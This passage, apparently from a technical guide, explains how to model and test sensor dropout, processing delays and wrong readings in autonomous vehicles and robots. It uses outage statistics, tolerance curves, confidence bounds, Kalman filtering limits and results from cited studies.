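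A timeout delays a scan without necessarily losing it, but the delays can build up. Zhao and colleagues found that the whole system's response time rose more steeply once lidar processing exceeded 100 milliseconds, partly because an unfinished scan holds up the next one. If scans arrive every 100 milliseconds, each takes 120 milliseconds to process, and the software discards none, the backlog grows by 20 milliseconds per scan and reaches two seconds after 100 scans. A simulator that draws a new delay for every reading never produces this backlog.

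*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports delays from five ten-minute runs for a full-size car using Autoware, an open-source driving system. The delays cover the time from sensor data to driving decision, excluding the sensor's own delay and the brakes' response.

| | Delay | Distance travelled at 25 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 522 ms | 13 m |
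| 99th percentile | 1,037 ms | 26 m |
| Maximum | 1,418 ms | 35 m |

The exact values may be unreliable, because the paper gives one component a 99th percentile above its maximum. In the same car, the lidar delivered 9.5 to 10 scans a second, but the software that located the car from these scans produced only 7.5 positions a second. At least a fifth of the scans therefore produced no position, so the delay had caused dropout. Messages can also be lost between programs. In a bench test with ten programs reading one camera, a widely used messaging system lost 2.4% of the messages, while two alternatives lost none.

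Some of the longest delays come from the neural networks. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed a lane-detection network on unchanging input. More than 95% of the runs took less than 160 milliseconds, but the slowest took 340. Rarer delays take longer to measure, so *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for in-car computers, uses the 99.9th percentile as a compromise that keeps a benchmark run to about a day. A car producing ten results a second would still exceed that delay 36 times an hour, and the benchmark does not show how long the worst delay of a day would be.

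### Faults that come with difficult driving

Most simulated faults are unrelated to what is happening around the vehicle. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024), for example, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues placed rectangular fault zones at random in a simulated maze. Inside a zone, the robot's camera image turned black or its lidar readings became very noisy. The fault lasted as long as the robot stayed in the zone, which is more realistic than losing each reading independently. But the zone was as likely to cover an open space as a tight corner.

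Statisticians call data *missing completely at random* when the losses are unrelated to the situation. *Missing at random* is a weaker condition, under which the chance of a loss may depend on values in the log, such as processor load. Data are *missing not at random* when the chance depends on something that isn't in the log, often the missing value itself, as with the sensor in the previous section that loses the car ahead at close range.

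Low sun, spray and tunnels cause sensor losses that depend on the state of the world, so a random process with a constant failure probability does not reproduce them. Low sun can saturate a camera just when the driver behind is also dazzled. Spray from a lorry hides the lorry on a wet road, where braking takes longer. A tunnel one kilometre long blocks satellite signals for every car on every trip, for 40 seconds at 25 metres per second, and the light reaching the camera changes abruptly at both ends.

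Computing delays also depend on the traffic. Zhao and colleagues found that the longest processing times typically occurred in heavy traffic and near-accidents, because close, dense obstacles reflect more laser light and give the computer more data to process. They report several emergencies in which a delay in lidar processing forced the car to brake hard. In *COLA*, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) also traced slow responses to bursts of computation caused by traffic. The effect depends on the software. In the 2022 timing study, processing time varied greatly between city, residential and open-road scenes for an object detector that proposes regions and then examines each one, but not for a detector that processes the image in a single pass.

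A sensor's average drop rate can be far below its drop rate in difficult driving. Suppose that 5% of driving is difficult and that a sensor loses 20% of its readings there but only 0.2% elsewhere. The overall drop rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.2%, or about 1.2%, and 84% of the losses occur during difficult driving. A test that spreads a 1.2% drop rate evenly would match the log's average, but its drop rate during difficult driving would be about one-seventeenth of the sensor's.

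To find out whether sensor failures depend on the driving situation, a tester has to know what the situation was while the sensor wasn't reporting. That information has to come from another source, such as a second sensor, a map, weather records or the processor load. The tester can then estimate the failure and recovery probabilities separately for heavy and light traffic, or for wet and dry roads. If a fleet doesn't drive in heavy rain, the tester can't use its records to estimate these probabilities for heavy rain.

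### Readings that arrive but are wrong

When a sensor stops sending data, software can detect the gap, but many real faults leave no gap. Possenti and colleagues list a driver program crash that stops all data separately from a radar that sends outdated target lists and from software that puts frames in the wrong order. In the last two cases data keep arriving, so a log of arrivals looks normal. Logged images may still reveal a frozen camera if successive images are identical in every pixel, because the noise of a working camera makes an exact repeat very unlikely.

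Satellite positioning often fails in this way in city streets. When a signal reaches the car only by reflecting off a building, it travels farther than the direct path, so the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite but still computes a position. *Statistical Analysis of GNSS Multipath Errors in Urban Canyons* used measurements from a vehicle driving through a city centre to study these errors separately from those of direct signals, which were generally centred on zero. *Scalable Bayesian Distributional Regression for GNSS Multipath Error Modeling with Uncertainty Quantification* argues that a realistic error model has to include the surroundings, since errors can be larger among tall buildings than in an open field. Both works concern the size of the errors. Neither provides the data needed for a dropout test on how often positioning stops completely in streets and for how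 long.

Some receivers do give a warning. On the race car, one of two satellite receivers began to report an uncertainty of metres about 750 seconds into a run. The software used only the other receiver until the first recovered. A test with perfect fault flags would represent this case well, but not one in which the receiver accepts a reflected signal as good.

Trains have a similar problem. They commonly calculate their speed and position from the rotation of their wheels and correct the position whenever they pass a beacon in the track. On a slippery rail, a braking wheel may turn as if the train were moving at 15 metres per second when it is moving at 20. After four seconds, the calculated position is 20 metres behind the true one, even though every reading arrived on time and looked plausible. The error arises under braking, when position matters most, and if the train misses the next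 beacon, the error remains until the one after. Published counts of wheel slip, missed beacons and radio interruptions with matching exposure times are hard to find. Railways set requirements for radio performance, but these don't show how the radios perform in service.

Dropout tests do not cover wrong readings like these, which a policy's memory takes in as if they were good.

### Fitting the two-state model to a log

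A tester can estimate the two-state model's failure probability *f* and recovery probability *r* by counting transitions. The invented log below covers 40,000 steps at 10 readings a second, or 67 minutes, and has 400 missing readings in 96 outages. It starts with the sensor working and ends during an outage.

| Length of outage | Number of outages |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 60 |
| 2 steps | 20 |
| 3 steps | 10 |
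| 50 steps | 5 |
| 20 steps, then the log ends | 1 |

The failure probability is the number of failures divided by the number of working steps. The recovery probability is the number of recoveries divided by the number of failed steps that have a next step in the log:

f = 96/39,600 = 0.0024, r = 95/399 = 0.238

These values imply a drop rate of f/(f + r) = 1.0%, the same as in the log. This agreement is almost useless as a check. Every outage has one start and, unless the log cuts it off, one end, so estimates made this way reproduce the drop rate of nearly any log.

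The outage lengths are a real check. The model predicts that 96 × (1 − r)^(n−1) outages will last at least *n* steps.

| Outages of at least | In the log | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 36 | 73 |
| 4 steps | 6 | 42 |
| 20 steps | 6 | 0.5 |
| 50 steps | 5 or 6 | 0.0002 |

The fitted mean outage is 4.2 steps, but no outage in the log has that length. Under the fitted model, a five-second outage should happen about once in 7,000 hours, but there were at least five in 67 minutes. A tester who simulated faults from this fit would get the right drop rate but would almost never test the outages most likely to cause a collision. Modeling short and long outages separately fixes this. Short outages begin with probability 90/39,600 per working step and last 1.4 steps on average. Long ones begin with probability 6/39,600 per working step and last 50 steps. The simulator can produce the long outages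 with the chain of failed states described in the previous section.

**Outages cut off by the end of the log.** The last outage had lasted 20 steps when the log ended, so its full length is unknown. Leaving it out, or treating it as complete at 20 steps, makes long outages look shorter than they are. Transition counting avoids this problem because it adds the 19 steps at which the sensor failed to recover to the denominator of *r* and adds nothing to the numerator. For the six long outages alone, this gives a mean of (250 + 19)/5 = 54 steps, compared with 45 if the last one is treated as complete. To estimate the whole distribution of lengths, a tester can use the Kaplan-Meier method from medical statistics, which uses each cut-off outage up to the point where observation stopped. Both methods assume that the log ended for a reason unrelated to the outage. If the recorder shares a power supply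 with the sensor, the worst outages may also end the log.

Six long outages in 67 minutes is 5.4 an hour, but six is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the outages occur independently, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 12 an hour. Even when an event has not occurred in *T* hours, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*T* per hour. The Pony.ai study covered 200 hours, so a fault that never appeared in it could still occur as often as once every 67 hours.

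**Shared causes.** If two sensors each miss 400 of the 40,000 readings and fail independently, they should both be missing at about 4 steps. A much larger overlap suggests a shared cause, but a significance test that treats steps as independent will mislead, because two 50-step outages that coincide by chance already overlap at 50 steps. A better method is to shift one sensor's log in time by a random amount, wrap the end round to the beginning, and count the overlap again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance alone produces an overlap as large as the real one. Making the same comparison within periods of similar weather and traffic helps to distinguish a fault in a shared cable from the effect of rain on both sensors. Outages that follow each other by a second or two are also worth looking for, since they may occur when a computer restarts its sensors in turn.

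### A test on a real set of broken sensors

Tests that use a recorded fault pattern are rare. One comes from nuclear fusion, where a controller must keep hot plasma in a chosen shape inside a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds the plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the DIII-D tokamak that read 114 magnetic sensor channels. In real experimental sessions, 33 of these channels (29%) were out of use. The researchers removed the same 33 channels in simulation and tested each policy on 120 plasma shapes.

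In training, each channel went missing independently with probability *p* at the start of a run and stayed missing until the end. The policy received the channel's average value instead, with no flag to indicate that the reading was missing. The test applied the real mask to four policies trained at *p* = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and to a fifth trained only on that mask.

The specialised policy was the most accurate, with a mean shape error of 3.4 centimetres. The error was 4.1 centimetres for the policy trained at 0.3 and 5.4 for the one trained at 0.1. The policy trained at 0.5 had a mean error of 3.9 centimetres, but on some shapes it lost the intended type of plasma boundary. The position error of the boundary's crossing point had a standard deviation of 15.4 centimetres across shapes, compared with 1.6 for the policy trained at 0.3. Anyone who compared only mean shape errors would still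 have picked the policy trained at 0.5. The policy trained at 0.7 also lost the intended boundary type on some shapes.

The number of missing channels may explain this. At *p* = 0.3, a training run has 34 channels missing on average, give or take 5, so masks with 33 missing are common. At 0.1 the average is 11 and at 0.5 it is 57, so a mask with 33 missing would practically never occur in training.

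Another result in the paper weakens this explanation. To compare design features, Sorokin and colleagues also trained policies without dropout and tested them on the same mask. The full design reached a shape error of 4.0 centimetres, about the same as the policy trained at a dropout rate of 0.3. It is unclear why training with no dropout should work well when training with a little works badly. Each dropout rate had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

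The test also matched real faults only in which channels were missing. The mask stayed fixed during each run because the operators of the real machine identify broken sensors beforehand and exclude them for the whole experiment. The policy reads only current measurements, so it has no memory that an outage could corrupt. Sorokin and colleagues leave sensors that fail mid-experiment to future work.

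## Measuring how performance falls as faults get worse

The tokamak policies all faced the same 33 broken channels, so the results do not show how many more channels they could have lost. To find a policy's limit, a tester repeats the same test at several fault levels and plots the failure rate, or another measure of performance, against the fault level to get a tolerance curve. The tolerance threshold is the highest fault level at which the policy still meets a criterion chosen in advance.

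### What to settle before the first run

The tester freezes the network's weights, the filling rule, the normalisation and any fault detector so that every point on the curve describes the same system. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) did this in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, although they pushed a simulated four-legged robot instead of dropping its sensor readings. They tested the final version of each trained policy, with its own normalisation values, at every strength of push. If a tester picked whichever saved version did best at each level, the curve could mix results from different versions and would not describe any single policy.

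The criterion needs a limit, a time window and a required success rate. For the car follower, the criterion could be that the gap stays above 2 metres from the start of the outage until 30 seconds after it ends, in at least 95% of runs. The choice of window can change a result considerably. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) compares robot arms whose camera image either turns black or freezes after the gripper has closed. With one version of the robot policy GR00T, the arm dropped the object 36 percentage points more often when the image turned black than when it froze. The difference fell to 16 and 17 points when measured over two shorter windows.

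The criterion should count failures instead of averaging reward. If the car follower earns the same reward for every second of a 60-second run, and 7 of 200 runs end in a collision after 50 seconds, the mean reward falls by only 0.6%. The tester should also measure how long the car takes to return to its normal following distance once readings resume. Failed runs never recover, so leaving them out makes recovery look faster than it is. The tester can avoid this by counting failed runs as slower than every successful run and reporting the median.

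Measuring recovery time can reveal delays that failure counts miss. In *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, Zhang and Jiao (2026) added a recovery module to a simulated drone that navigates by camera. With an eight-second blackout, the drone completed 93 of 96 flights, compared with 70 without the module, but it typically ended 12.7 seconds behind schedule, compared with 0.1 seconds without the module. Whether the module is an improvement depends on whether the mission allows for that delay.

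### Choosing the axis and the levels

A drop-rate axis suits frequent short losses, such as messages lost between programs. An outage-length axis suits a radar that restarts, and a delay axis suits a slow computer. The delay axis would have to extend beyond 1.4 seconds to cover the slowest response recorded in the Autoware car.

When losses are independent, a higher drop rate also makes outages longer on average. In an early graded test by Hu and colleagues in 2023, the mean outage therefore grew from about 3 steps at a drop rate of 67% to 10 steps at 90%. A policy that fails at 90% may need more readings overall or may be unable to handle ten-step outages, and a single performance curve can't show which.

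A two-dimensional grid varies the rate and the length separately. For a sensor that takes 10 readings a second, the number of outages per hour in each cell is:

| Drop rate | Mean outage of 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 36 | 7 |
| 5% | 1,800 | 180 | 36 |
| 20% | 7,200 | 720 | 144 |

In the two-state model, some combinations of drop rate and mean outage length are impossible. Because the failure probability cannot exceed 1, the mean outage at a drop rate *L* is at least *L*/(1 − *L*) steps, or 4 steps at a drop rate of 80%.

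In the cell with a 1% drop rate and 50-step outages, about 88% of one-minute runs contain no fault, so a high success rate mostly reflects normal driving. A better way to test long, rare outages is to put exactly one in every run. The start time can be random, although an outage does more damage at some moments than at others (see the section on the worst pattern of faults).

Even a grid measures performance only at the combinations it includes. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) tests controllers at six outage lengths and with several sensing problems at once. The controllers that did best with the combined problems were not the best with a long outage alone.

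The policy's behaviour can also determine how long an outage lasts. Zhang and Jiao tested a dark zone 1.35 metres long, in which the drone's camera did not work. At its normal speed, the drone would cross the zone in 7 seconds, so the outage would last about as long as the eight-second blackout. But a drone that stopped and waited completed 93 of 96 flights with the timed blackout and none of 96 with the dark zone, because its camera never started working again. Performance under such a fault should therefore be plotted against the length of the zone in metres.

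A rough calculation helps to choose the outage lengths to test. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the car ahead starts braking to a stop just as the outage begins. If the follower brakes just as hard but starts *t* seconds later, the gap shrinks by 25*t* metres. To leave at least 2 metres between the cars, *t* can be at most 28/25, or about 1.1 seconds. Outages of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds would cover both sides of this limit. If a trial run shows that the policy fails at much shorter or longer outages, the tester can adjust the levels before running the real test with new scenarios.

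### The same scenarios at every level

If each level has its own random traffic, a drop in success may come from harder traffic instead of longer outages. The tester should therefore repeat the same scenarios at every level, with the same movements of the car ahead and the same sensor noise. The tester can also match the faults across levels. For random losses, the tester draws one number between 0 and 1 for each reading, reuses those numbers at every level, and drops a reading if its number is below the drop rate. All readings missing at 5% are then also missing at 10%. For single outages, the tester keeps the start time the same and changes only the length.

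Matched runs make differences easier to detect when the results at two levels are positively correlated, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows for an economic simulation. If A and B are the scores of one scenario at two levels, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where the σ's are the standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. If the standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.8, the variance is a fifth of what it would be with unrelated scenarios, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision. With no correlation, matching gains nothing but also costs nothing.

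When trials are scored as success or failure, only scenarios whose outcome differs between the two conditions being compared are informative. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a difference of 20 percentage points between two policies at conventional power. The exact number depends on how often one policy succeeds where the other fails.

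### What one count can support

Suppose a policy succeeds in *s* of *n* independent runs at one level. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a lower bound on its true success rate. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = s to n

The left side is the probability of at least *s* successes if the true rate is *p*. If the true rate were below the bound, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. When every run succeeds, the left side reduces to pⁿ, so pⁿ = 0.05 and the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

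| Runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |

A policy that fails almost half the time could therefore still get a perfect score in five runs. Supporting a claim of a very low accident rate takes far more runs, as explained in the section on safety claims.

Other intervals give slightly different answers. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the approximate Wilson interval, which runs from 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten runs. It is two-sided, so it isn't directly comparable with the bounds above. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. Its lower bound is the one the exact method would give with one more success, so five successes in five runs give 61% instead of 55%. The normal approximation is unsuitable here because its interval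 has zero width when there are no failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends the Wilson or exact interval when the rate is close to 0 or 1.

All these methods assume independent runs, but two runs in the same scenario may share a cause of failure. Zhang and Jiao flew twice in each of their 48 scenes. If all 96 flights had succeeded and been independent, the lower bound on the success rate would have been 97%. If the second flight in each scene always repeated the outcome of the first, only 48 results would be independent and the bound would fall to 94%. Zhang and Jiao allowed for this dependence by resampling whole scenes when they computed their intervals.

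### From counts to a threshold

In this invented example, the car follower drives the same 200 scenarios at each of six fault levels, with one outage per run. The criterion above applies, with a required success rate of 95% and a one-sided lower bound at 95% confidence.

| Outage | Failures in 200 runs | Success rate | Lower bound | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 98.5% | – |
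| 0.5 s | 1 | 99.5% | 97.7% | 0.9 s |
| 1.0 s | 3 | 98.5% | 96.2% | 2.4 s |
| 1.5 s | 7 | 96.5% | 93.5% | 6.8 s |
| 2.0 s | 22 | 89.0% | 84.7% | 9.5 s |
| 3.0 s | 91 | 54.5% | 48.4% | 21 s |

The threshold is 1.5 seconds based on the observed success rate but 1.0 second based on the lower bound, because seven failures in 200 runs could easily come from a policy whose true success rate is below 95%. Claims about tolerance should use the lower bound, since otherwise a tester with few runs could report a long threshold by luck.

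As the fault level rises from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, the median recovery time nearly triples, although only four more scenarios fail. If the three scenarios that failed at 1.0 second also failed at 1.5, the outcome changed in four scenarios, always for the worse. If there were no real difference between the levels, all four changes would be for the worse with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, so the increase in failures is weak evidence on its own. From 1.5 to 2.0 seconds, the same reasoning gives 15 changes, all for the worse, with a probability of 1 in 32,768.

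Confirming 1.5 seconds would take about 600 runs at the same failure rate. But the tester can't keep adding runs until the level passes, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. The tester has to either fix the number of runs beforehand or use a sequential method designed for repeated checks. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing two policies, which saves up to 32% of the trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to measures other than success and failure.

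Testing six levels creates a similar problem, because each level is another chance to pass by luck if the tester reports the highest level that passes, wherever it lies on the curve. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each level would need a bound at 99.17% confidence instead of 95%. Zhang and Jiao used this confidence level for their six comparisons with other controllers. In the example, the correction lowers the bound for 1.0 second to just under 95%, and the threshold falls to 0.5 seconds.

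Testing in a fixed order avoids this loss. The tester starts with no fault, moves up one level at a time and stops at the first level whose ordinary 95% bound fails to meet the requirement. The tester can report too high a threshold only by passing the first level at which the policy is actually inadequate, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The threshold therefore remains 1.0 second. This guarantee holds only if the tester chose the order before looking at the results, and it covers only the levels tested, not every length between them.

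### When the policy is trained again

All 200 runs used one set of weights. Retraining the same network from a different random start can produce a policy with a different threshold, and more runs with the first policy do not reduce this uncertainty. Banuş and colleagues therefore trained their controller three times, ran 100 episodes per policy at every combination of direction and strength, and separated the variation between policies from the variation between episodes.

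Even if the policies from three training runs all pass, the formula for a perfect score gives a lower bound of only 37% on the share of training runs that would produce a passing policy. A practical approach for a car is to test the exact weights that will be installed and repeat the test after every retraining. If the tester trains ten policies and keeps the one with the best curve, that curve probably overstates the policy's performance, and the policy needs a new test on scenarios that weren't used to choose it.

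### Reading a flat curve

A flat curve may mean that the policy copes well with missing observations, that it hardly uses new observations, or that the simulator never injects the faults. Zhuang, Fan and colleagues (2025) obtained a flat curve with a simulated robot arm in *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control*. Their policy plans the whole task from its first observations and normally revises the rest of the plan after every 12 actions. When an observation is missing, it continues with its current plan.

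Average success over ten difficult tasks was 52% at a drop probability of 0.35 and 51% at 0.70. Comparing these rates with those of a version that plans once and never revises its plan can help explain why success fell so little. The table shows success rates in per cent for five of the tasks and for all ten.

| Task | No loss | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Plans once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
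| Pull with a stick | 45 | 43 | 41 | 42 | 12 |
| Pick out of a hole | 58 | 54 | 53 | 57 | 50 |
| Push | 53 | 45 | 40 | 38 | 35 |
| Insert by hand | 29 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Average of ten tasks | 56 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 34 |

In the assembly task, the policy needs new observations but tolerates losing most of them. In picking an object out of a hole, new observations add little even when none are missing, so the flat curve is almost no evidence of tolerance. In pushing and inserting, the policy loses most or all of the benefit of new observations by a dropout level of 0.70. On average, the policy keeps about three-quarters of the benefit, so it uses new observations but can do without many of them.

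It is unclear what the drop probability means, because Zhuang and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the main text, they withhold each observation with this probability at every control cycle. A task of 200 actions has about 17 planning points, so roughly five new observations would get through at 0.70. In an appendix, however, they define it as the probability that observations go missing in a given rollout (a complete run). Under that definition, 30% of the runs at 0.70 would contain no fault, and the curve would be much weaker evidence of tolerance.

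If the second definition is correct, average success should fall in a straight line, because each increase in the probability replaces some fault-free runs with affected ones. A line through the results at 0 and 0.35 gives 48.5% at 0.70, while the reported figure is 51.4%. The difference is too small to show which definition is correct.

The scoring method also inflates the results. Zhuang and colleagues evaluated the policy repeatedly during training, on 20 episodes each time, and averaged the five best results. If a policy with a constant true success rate of 50% went through 20 such evaluations, its five best would average about 64%. If the five best come from different points in training at each drop probability, the curve also doesn't show how a single frozen policy's performance changes as more observations are dropped.

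The filling rule affects the comparison with two other policies. These policies plan only a short way ahead, and the arm stood still whenever an observation was missing. At 0.35, their average success rates fell from 48.9% to 20.5% and from 43.5% to 20.0%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar, motionless inputs, but standing still also uses up time, which may account for part of the fall.

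The limited physical trials were consistent with the flat curve. A robot arm sorting towels succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, and its success rate was the same when observations went missing. The lower bound on that success rate is 82%.

### Slopes and cliffs

Average performance can decline gradually for two reasons. Performance may get slightly worse in every scenario, or it may fail sharply in each scenario at a different fault level. For the car follower, an outage of 1.5 seconds might be harmless in light traffic but always cause a collision when the car ahead brakes hard. Averaging over many scenarios turns these sharp limits into a smooth slope. With matched scenarios, the tester can distinguish the two cases by following each scenario from one fault level to the next.

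A cliff is a steep fall in performance between neighbouring fault levels. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, two policies trained without dropped frames scored close to zero on simulated robots once the drop rate exceeded 67%. A policy trained with dropped frames lost almost none of its score on a walking robot at 80%, but its training had included a harsher drop rate of 90%. A vehicle should operate at fault levels well below a cliff, because a small error in the estimated level would otherwise put it past the cliff. The tester can locate the cliff more precisely with new runs at additional levels.

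Banuş and colleagues estimate the push strength at which survival drops to 50% by drawing a straight line between the two nearest levels tested. If survival never drops that far, they report only that the limit lies beyond the strongest push. The 50% point is a compact way to compare robots, but a robot at that point falls half the time, so a safety criterion needs a much higher success rate. The straight line also assumes that nothing unusual happens between the two levels.

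Fan and Han (2026), in *SPIN*, tested controllers for ten simulated drones that coordinate their movements. In a dropout test, they removed individual coordinates from the controllers' inputs at rates of 0, 10, 25, 40 and 60%, ran five trials at each rate, and reported the drones' mean final distance from their targets. In a separate test with sensor noise, they did not draw lines connecting the results at different noise levels, because several controllers did not get steadily worse as the noise increased.

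Their error bars show one standard deviation. With five trials, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 1.24 standard deviations to each side, so it is wider than the bars. For example, without dropout, one learned controller brought the drones closer to several targets by an average of 11.1 units, with a standard deviation of 9.6. The interval runs from −0.8 to 23.1, so these five trials do not establish that the controller helps.

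Five trials can show a large, consistent collapse, but not a difference of a few per cent between levels or where a threshold lies. If all five runs at a level had met a success criterion, the lower bound on the success rate would be 55%. Fan and Han present the dropout test as a comparison between controllers, not a validation of sensors. The differences between controllers at each of the five shared starting positions would support that comparison better than separate error bars for each controller.

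### What a single number hides

A curve is awkward to put in a results table, so researchers often reduce it to one number. Noronha and Liang use relative degradation, which is the change in performance divided by the performance without dropout. A fall in success rate from 90% to 81% and one from 40% to 36% both count as −10%, although the second policy fails most of the time with or without dropout.

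The area under the curve, or the average over all levels, can hide a cliff. Suppose two policies have these success rates at six levels of increasing difficulty:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 70% |
| Policy B | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% | 58% | 50% | 70% |

If the criterion is 95% and there are enough runs to confirm the rates, Policy A has a threshold at level 4, while Policy B doesn't meet the criterion at any level. A is the better choice for a vehicle whose faults never exceed level 3, but at level 5 it is much more dangerous than B. The average also depends on which levels the tester included. Without the last two levels, the average is 100% for A and 78% for B.

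Banuş and colleagues report an average of this kind over 60 combinations of push direction and strength. Their controller averaged 77.29% survival, and an older one averaged 50.35%. They treat the average as secondary to the curves because it depends on which combinations are tested. Zhang and Jiao instead use the result on the worse of their two outage types as the main score. The drone that stops and waits scores zero on this measure, though it would average 48% over both types.

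## What tests with missing observations have found

A tolerance curve shows where one policy fails, but not whether a better policy could tolerate more missing observations. For simple systems, control theory gives an upper limit, the level of observation loss beyond which no controller can keep its average error bounded. Tests of learned policies show how far memory and training help below that limit.

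### The limit for any controller

When a robot balances a light, three-metre pole with a heavy weight on top, the pole falls faster the further it leans. If measurements stop arriving, any error in the robot's estimate of the lean therefore grows by a factor of about 1.2 every tenth of a second. An error of one centimetre becomes 6 centimetres after one second and 38 after two.

In 2004, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how many readings such a system can lose. In the simplest case, a single number *x* describes the state:

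x_{t+1} = a·x_t + w_t, y_t = x_t + v_t

Here *a* is the growth factor per step, w_t is a random disturbance, y_t is the sensor reading and v_t is its noise. Each reading arrives with probability *q*, independently of the others. A Kalman filter estimates the state by combining the model's prediction with each reading that arrives, and uses the prediction alone when none does. For this system, no other method using the same readings has a smaller mean-square error, so a learned policy can't estimate the state any better.

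The mean-square error stays bounded only if

q > 1 − 1/a²

Each missing reading multiplies the squared error by about a². If each reading arrives with probability q, an outage lasts at least *n* steps with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so outages of that length add about [a²(1 − q)]ⁿ to the average squared error. The sum over all *n* is finite only if a²(1 − q) is less than 1. For the pole, a² is 1.44, so more than 31% of the readings must arrive to keep the average finite.

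Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system whose error grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, which puts the limit at 36% of readings arriving. The estimation error grew sharply when 30% of the readings arrived, but not when 40% did. The formula for this limit is exact for a single quantity and for larger systems with only one unstable direction. For other systems it gives a minimum, and the true requirement may be higher.

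In the two-state model with recovery probability *r*, an outage lasts at least *n* steps with probability (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹, and the same sum is finite only if a²(1 − r) is less than 1. The condition becomes

r > 1 − 1/a², or a mean outage B = 1/r below 1/(1 − 1/a²)

| Error growth per step, *a* | Minimum arrival rate, independent losses | Longest mean outage, two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 9% | 10.8 steps |
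| 1.1 | 17% | 5.8 steps |
| 1.2 | 31% | 3.3 steps |
| 1.5 | 56% | 1.8 steps |
| 2 | 75% | 1.3 steps |

This condition does not include the failure probability *f*, which determines how often outages begin. If the average over outages is infinite, it stays infinite when outages become rarer. The two versions of a 5% drop rate from the section on simulation therefore fall on opposite sides of the pole's limit, with independent losses far inside it and the Markov process, which has a mean outage of 20 steps, far outside.

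The limit is a length of time rather than a number of steps. If the robot measured the pole 100 times a second, the error would grow by only 1.8% per step and the mean outage could last up to 28 steps, or 0.28 seconds. This is close to the limit of 0.33 seconds at 10 readings a second.

In a later paper with the same main title, *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Mo and Sinopoli (2012) studied losses that follow a Markov process and found that the probability of a large error falls only as a power of its size. For the pole, the chance that the squared error exceeds a value *M* falls roughly as M^(−c), where c = −ln(1 − r)/(2 ln a). The average is finite when *c* is greater than 1. With a mean outage of 20 steps, *c* is only 0.14, so the average is infinite, and an error a thousand times larger is only about seven times rarer. A real pole would hit the floor long before the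 error grew that large, so in practice an infinite average in the linear model means that the robot regularly drops the pole.

### Why a bounded average is not enough

A system inside the limit can still be dangerous. If each of the pole-balancing robot's readings has an independent 50% chance of being lost, its mean-square error is bounded. But at 10 readings a second, an outage of ten or more readings in a row begins about 18 times an hour, and each outage multiplies the error by at least six.

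The formula gives no useful limit for the car follower. Errors in the estimated gap add up during an outage, but they do not multiply as the pole's errors do. The growth factor is therefore 1, and the mean-square error stays bounded for any arrival rate above zero, or for any finite mean outage in the two-state model. But the estimated gap can be 12 metres too long after two seconds if the car ahead brakes hard, as in the section on simulation.

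*Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) uses a criterion closer to safety, the probability that the estimator's error variance stays below a chosen limit. A tester could set that limit from the margin the vehicle needs, such as the 2-metre minimum gap in the previous section. The calculation assumes a linear system, a correct model and perfect knowledge of which readings arrived, so for a neural network that controls a legged robot or a car, the tester has to run experiments.

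### Four simulated robots and seven kinds of policy

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on four simulated robots: a two-legged runner, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". One policy had no memory. The others were a gated recurrent network, two state-space models (recurrent memories with a linear update), a plain transformer and two modified transformers. They trained each policy by trial and error for one million steps, from eight random starts, and used 100 evaluation episodes.

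With all sensors working, the memoryless policy often earned the highest reward, because a single observation of these robots contains nearly everything needed to control them. The plain transformer did best on the two-legged runner, but on the harder robots the policies with memory earned less than the memoryless one, by varying amounts.

Sensor failures lowered the reward of every policy. The memoryless policy lost the most on average, particularly on the hopper and the walker. The plain transformer had the highest median reward on all four robots. The recurrent and state-space policies occasionally did slightly better than the memoryless one, but more often they had a larger share of very poor episodes. On the ant, most policies with memory gained little from it.

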